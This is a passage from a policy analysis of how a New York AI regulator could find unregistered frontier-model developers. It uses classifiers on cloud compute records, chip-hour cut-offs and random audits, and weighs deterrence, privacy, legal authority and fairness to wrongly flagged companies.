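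They labelled every auction with two or more bidders as fair and treated the single-bidder auctions as unlabelled. The features included the ratio of the bid to the maximum price, how long the auction was open, how many auctions the firm had entered, and whether it had dealt with the same buyer before. Using DEDPUL, the density-comparison method described earlier, they estimated that 46% of the single-bidder auctions resembled the fair ones, and they called the remaining 54% suspicious.

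DEDPUL's estimate is an upper limit, so for the register it gives the largest number of developers that could be missing. In the Russian study, the labelled class is fair auctions, so the 54% is the minimum share of auctions that differ from the fair ones, if the method's assumptions hold. A regulator that cited the Russian study as a precedent would need to explain that its own figure is a maximum.

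An auction can also differ from a fair one without being corrupt. In nearly all of the most suspicious auctions, the firm had bid exactly the maximum price. A firm with a corrupt arrangement would do this, but so would an honest monopolist that expected no competition. Goryunova and colleagues found two patterns that looked more like short-lived firms set up to win a contract, and a third that could have been either corruption or an ordinary monopoly. They did not verify any individual case.

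They also acknowledge that some of the auctions they labelled as fair were probably corrupt, for instance because one person had registered several firms to make the auction look competitive. The register could contain a milder version of this error. A cautious company might register even though it is below the compute threshold, and the classifier would then learn from a company that isn't legally a developer. With only eight names on the register, DIGIT could check by asking each company how much computing power it had used.

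### How close these cases are to AI developers

The table compares the searches on the points that matter most for the register. It leaves out the Brazilian study, whose labels came from official records, as DIGIT's would.

| Search | Labelled positives | How common positives are | Source of the labels | Checks on flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers (running example) | 8 companies | 0.04% of unlabelled entities | Compliance | None yet |
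| Livestock farms | Thousands of images | 0.4% of images | Environmental groups' count | 73% of 4,659 correct, on images |
| Massage businesses | 920 businesses | Unknown | Businesses' own advertisements | None reported |
| Greek energy firms | 37 firms | About 1% of unlabelled firms, by the study's estimate | Enforcement | Two of the top six inspected, both non-compliant |
| Chinese taxpayers | Half of the known evaders | Roughly 10% to 50% of taxpayers | Tax data, with half the labels hidden at random | None reported |
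| Russian auctions | About 700,000 auctions | At most 46% of unlabelled auctions | Assumed compliance | None |

None of the other searches had both as few labels and as few positives as the register would. The Greek study had the closest number of labels, but that was still more than four times as many, and officials had already removed most ordinary firms from the pool. The livestock study shows that a classifier can find rare positives, but it had thousands of examples of something easy to recognise from the air.

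The livestock and massage studies give a rough idea of the range of results a regulator might get. The livestock classifier wrongly flagged about 1,260 locations among nearly 1.7 million tiles without a farm, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.07%. At that rate and with the same 70% recall, a classifier for the 10,000-entity example would flag seven or eight non-developers and about three of the four missing developers. An investigator could check all of them within a few weeks.

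If the classifier did only as well as the one for massage businesses, a list of the top 1,000 entities would contain about two of the missing developers. Screening the table down to 300 heavy users first might reduce the list to 30, but a larger share of the remaining companies would resemble developers, so the classifier could well do worse. Purchase records are probably more like the massage data than the farm images, because a chatbot company and a developer can buy the same chips from the same provider.

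## From a ranked list to an investigation

Suppose a classifier for AI developers did far better than the one for massage businesses, finding 90% of the missing developers and wrongly flagging only 1% of non-developers. In the 10,000-entity example, it would flag, on average, 3.6 of the four missing developers and about 100 of the 9,988 non-developers. About 3.5% of its flags would be right, so an investigator would open about 29 files for each developer found.

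Precision is this low because the table has about 2,500 non-developers for every missing developer. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only three or four companies in the whole table, a false-positive rate of 0.036%.

Even the 3.5% precision depends on the classifier being able to recognise all four developers. If it can recognise the late laboratory but not the three industrial companies, it finds 0.9 developers on average, and precision falls to about 0.9%, or one correct flag in 112.

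Screening the table down to 300 heavy users might help less than it seems, because most of the original 100 false flags were probably heavy users anyway. If all of them were, the classifier would wrongly flag 35% of the 288 non-developers in that group, and precision would still be 3.5%. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of them, or about three, precision would be 56%.

### How many files to open

A small office is more likely to decide how many companies it can investigate than what false-positive rate it will accept. Suppose it opens the 20 highest-scoring files, and each developer the classifier can recognise has an even chance of being among them. If the classifier can recognise all four, the office finds two on average, so 10% of the files it opens lead to a developer. Opening the other 83 or so flagged files would find another 1.6 developers on average, about one for every 52 files.

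If each file took weeks of work, the office would probably stop at 20. If the first step were only a letter asking whether the company trains large models, the office might as well write to all 103, since a developer that was merely late in registering could well do so in reply.

A shortlist with no developers on it would be weak evidence that companies are complying. If the classifier could recognise only the late laboratory, the top 20 would contain no developer half the time, even though four developers remained unregistered.

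### Sorting by computing power instead

The regulator could also ignore the classifier and sort the table by chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of the chips' peak performance, and 56 million at 50%. So a cut-off of 56 million hours over 12 months should catch nearly every run that large completed within a year, if the regulator has linked the developer's accounts.

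Few organisations can pay for that much computing, which costs about $190 million at October's rental prices. Chip supply is also a limit. Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide in March 2026 could support only about 2,500 such runs a year, even if nobody used the chips for anything else. The largest companies use a big share of these chips, so the number of organisations above the cut-off should be much smaller.

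Suppose that 30 companies running large chatbots and similar services are above it, along with the 12 developers. After setting aside the eight registered developers, the regulator has 34 files to open, including those of the three industrial companies.

| Method | Files opened | Missing developers found, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier at a 1% false-positive rate, can recognise all four | 103 | 3.6 | 3.5% |
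| Same, can recognise only the late laboratory | 101 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Classifier's top 20, can recognise all four | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Same, can recognise only the late laboratory | 20 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Everyone above 56 million chip-hours | 34 | 4 | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but the size rule has a real advantage, which is that the law itself counts operations.

Simple rules do worse when they use a measure less closely related to what the regulator cares about. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, and OSHA tends to prioritise those with high past injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that OSHA could have averted up to twice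 as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

This is good evidence for machine learning in workplace safety, but finding AI developers differs in two ways. Past injuries are only a rough guide to present dangers, whereas chip-hours are much closer to the legal test for AI developers. The researchers could also learn from tens of thousands of workplaces, while the regulator has eight examples.

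According to a post from the Center for Progressive Reform, ranking workplaces by injury rate alone leads inspectors to visit many firms that comply fully and miss firms whose rates are low because they under-report injuries. A list sorted by chip-hours would similarly send investigators to 30 chatbot companies and miss any developer whose records understate its computing.

### Where a classifier might still help

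The hypothetical company described earlier spread a training run over three accounts and used 70 million chip-hours in total. If the regulator failed to link the subsidiary's account, the company would appear to have used 53 million, just under the cut-off. But its row would still show 24,500 chips in use at once for 90 days, most of them with fast links between machines. A classifier trained on registered laboratories would probably rank it near the top.

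Other middle-sized buyers could be worth checking for the same reason. A developer 30 days into a 90-day run on 32,000 chips has used only 23 million chip-hours, yet the law may already require it to register. Sorting by chip-hours would put it among companies that will never approach the threshold, but the classifier might pick it out.

An analyst's handwritten rule, such as checking anyone who uses more than 15,000 well-connected chips for over a month, might do the same. The classifier is worth having only if it finds developers that such a rule misses.

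The method may be most useful if legislators lower the threshold. At 10^25 operations, the cut-off falls to 5.6 million chip-hours, and all 300 heavy users in the example might exceed it. Reviewing them all by hand would take much longer, so a good ranking would save more work. The register would also be longer, which would give the classifier more examples to learn from.

### Random audits

If the regulator investigated only the highest-scoring companies, it would learn very little about the others. Suppose it audits the top 20 and finds only the late laboratory. If it applied that rate of one in 20 to all 9,992 unlabelled entities, it would estimate about 500 missing developers. If it assumed there were none outside the top 20, it would estimate one. It also wouldn't learn that the classifier had missed the industrial companies, because nobody would have looked at them.

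The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with this problem by running two kinds of audit, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains. It uses operational audits to find taxpayers who owe more. Its research audits cover about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random from different groups of taxpayers. The IRS uses only the research audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train the model that scores returns.

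Henderson and colleagues used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted adjustments raised a lot of money but gave a substantially biased estimate of underreporting. Including even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee that it would disappear.

Their own method does guarantee an unbiased estimate. It can reserve some audits for the riskiest returns, and it picks the rest at random, giving riskier returns a higher chance of selection. It then weights each audited return by the inverse of that chance, which is the correction described earlier for developers that seldom register. Raising the odds for risky returns brings in more money but makes the estimate less precise.

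A regulator could copy this design but not its scale, since 15,000 audits is more than the number of entities in the example. Bekker and Davis suggest that an analyst could estimate the share of positives by labelling a small random sample. That would work for the datasets they tested, where roughly a tenth or more of the cases were positive. It wouldn't work for finding four developers among 9,992 entities, because the chance that n random audits find at least one is about:

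1 − (1 − n/9,992)^4

With 100 audits, the chance is only 4%. The table shows how many audits the regulator would need under three sampling methods. The last row assumes the four developers account for 5% of the chip-hours that unlabelled entities use.

| How the regulator draws the sample | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a developer | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,992 entities, with equal chances | 1,590 | 5,270 |
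| The 292 unlabelled heavy users, with equal chances | 47 | 154 |
| All 9,992 entities, in proportion to chip-hours | 14 | 59 |

Weighting by chip-hours makes random audits practical and still gives every entity with any recorded use some chance of selection. It again works poorly for a developer whose accounts nobody has linked. The regulator would seldom select that developer, and if it did, the developer would represent many others in the estimate, which could then be far too high.

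A workable plan might have the regulator audit all 34 companies above the cut-off, a random quarter of the other 258 heavy users, and one in 100 of the remaining 9,700 entities. That makes 196 audits, most of which could consist of a letter and a short summary of what the company used its chips for.

In the example, these audits would find all four missing developers in the top group and none elsewhere. The regulator could then say, with 95% confidence, that the rest of the heavy users included no more than ten others. After 97 clean audits among the 9,700 small users, it could say with the same confidence only that the group included no more than about 300 developers. For those companies, it would have to rely on the records showing that they used too few chips to complete a run.

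The audits would also provide better data for retraining the classifier. They would supply 192 confirmed negatives, including the chatbot companies that are hardest to tell from developers. The set of known developers would grow from eight to 12 and include industrial companies for the first time. The regulator could also check where the old classifier had ranked the four new developers, and would see that it had found only one of them. When retraining, the regulator should weight the audited companies to account for their chances of selection. Otherwise, the classifier will treat companies with huge chatbots as typical non-developers.

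Random audits burden companies that have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues note that critics of the IRS programme object to the burden on compliant taxpayers, and that there is pressure to shrink the programme.

If a flagged company may be training a model now, a power meter could check the classifier's result. Suppose the meter detected 96% of developers and raised false alarms for 1% of non-developers, the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved for training runs in simulation. If its errors were unrelated to the classifier's, the 103 flags would shrink to about 3.5 developers and one false alarm, a precision of 78%. That figure is optimistic because some of the wrongly flagged companies will be training smaller models. The meter also can't detect a run that finished before it was installed.

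### Whether the search would deter anyone

Some companies will register only if they expect the regulator to find them otherwise. *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, models this kind of problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND recommends combining detection based on computing power with other methods, such as know-your-customer checks. These checks rely on information about who the customer is and what it intends to do, not on a compute threshold, so a developer can't avoid them just by splitting a run into smaller jobs.

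New York's penalties give a rough estimate of how likely detection must be to make registering the cheaper choice. Suppose a company cares only about money and its share of DIGIT's running costs is $1 million a year. If it registers, it pays $1 million. If it doesn't register and the state catches it after a full year, it pays the $1 million it owed and a $365,000 fine. If the state never finds it, it pays nothing. Registering is cheaper on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 73% (1 ÷ 1.365).

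If the attorney general also won the maximum $1 million for a first violation, which is legally uncertain, the break-even chance of detection would be 42% (1 ÷ 2.365). A company that expected registration to bring other costs, such as publishing a safety framework, would register only if the chance of detection were higher.

The classifier has a 90% chance of flagging the late laboratory, which is high enough to deter it in either case. The industrial companies face almost no chance of being flagged, so the classifier alone would not deter them. If the regulator announced that it would write to every company above 56 million chip-hours, the industrial companies would have to expect a letter. But other companies would then learn how much computing they could put through one account without attracting attention. Random audits are harder to plan around, though a one-in-100 chance of an audit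 is far below either break-even figure.

Deterrence could weaken as training gets cheaper. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so more of them have an incentive to acquire it as the cost falls. If the number of unregistered companies above the cut-off grew from 34 to 300 and the regulator could still investigate only 34, each company's chance of being investigated would drop from 100% to 11%.

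### Privacy and trade secrets

Almost everyone in the table has done nothing wrong, and their records may be sensitive. A drug company's chip rentals might show competitors when it started a new research programme. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that critics consider know-your-customer checks for cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. They add that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is legally and commercially feasible.

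They suggest combining signals before anyone looks at a customer's logs. For example, dangerous content together with a jump in computing use might justify a targeted inspection, unless the activity fits a verified customer's legitimate purpose. They are concerned with the misuse of finished models, but DIGIT could take the same approach. It would start with yearly totals and ask for detailed logs only if a company's use was large, looked like training, and remained unexplained after the company had a chance to reply.

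Cloud providers could also do the first stage of the analysis themselves. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government have providers keep records and report high-risk customers, using a compute threshold that the government would adjust over time. Under their scheme, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at certain fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

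If a warning were set at about 35 million chip-hours, half of New York's threshold, the hypothetical company's largest account, at 43 million, would trigger it. Its other two accounts, at 17 million and 10 million, would not. The regulator would receive the name of one company to question instead of a table of 10,000.

This privacy would prevent anyone from linking accounts across providers or training a classifier on the combined records. A developer that split its training run evenly among three providers would stay below every provider's warning threshold. Providers could partly address this by reporting medium-sized customers under code names derived from their payment details. The regulator could then add up the usage of matching accounts before learning whose they were. Because providers would be reporting on some of their best customers, the regulator would need to check their reports.

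Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they keep the full versions for five years. This protection doesn't cover purchase records that a regulator collects from somebody else. Leaving the detailed records with the providers would reduce the risk of a leak, and DIGIT could promise to delete the totals of companies it had cleared.

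### Legal authority

Even with staged checks, DIGIT may have no right to the records. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists ten sections, one of them on rulemaking, but none is headed inspections or provider records. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking power as broad, allowing the department to adopt rules "as needed". But a state rule could not override the federal limits on what cloud providers may disclose about their customers.

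New York's act may not survive unchanged, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the act could be a prime target. The Remote Access Security Act would be little help. It could lead to customer checks, but as the Carnegie Endowment describes them, these concern whether a buyer is restricted or licensed under export law.

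For now, the regulator could write to companies it identifies from public information, ask providers for voluntary summaries, and seek a subpoena or court order in individual cases.

### Wrongful suspicion

At a precision of 3.5%, fewer than 4 of every 100 flagged companies would be unregistered developers. Some of the others would be exempt, and many would never have trained a large model. A score alone therefore can't justify a penalty and would be weak grounds for a search.

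The law already requires a hearing before DIGIT can levy the daily fine. But a subpoena or a leaked list of suspects could harm a company long before then, so it should get a chance to explain much earlier. The regulator could proceed in this order:

1. Check public sources for the company's revenue and whether it offers a model in New York.
2. Write to the company, say which records raised the question, and ask what the chips were for.
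3. If the answer is missing or implausible, subpoena basic account and payment details from the provider.
4. Seek a court order for detailed usage logs, or inspect the site.
5. Give formal notice and hold a hearing before imposing a fine.

The first two steps would probably clear most companies with little effort. Site inspections belong near the end because they take a lot of work and show only what is happening during the visit.

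An early letter would also warn a real evader, which might move its training elsewhere or delete its own records. Before writing to the company, the regulator could reduce this risk by asking the provider to preserve the account's logs. The provider's copy would survive, but nobody outside the provider would see it unless the company failed to explain itself.

The letter should give a reason that the company can check. Its engineers can confirm or correct a claim like "You used 70 million chip-hours last year." They would find it much harder to answer "Your purchases resemble those of registered developers," and with a complicated classifier the regulator might not be able to say which purchases it meant. If the company gives a good explanation, DIGIT should confirm in writing that it has closed the file and record the reason, so that it doesn't send the same letter after next year's ranking.
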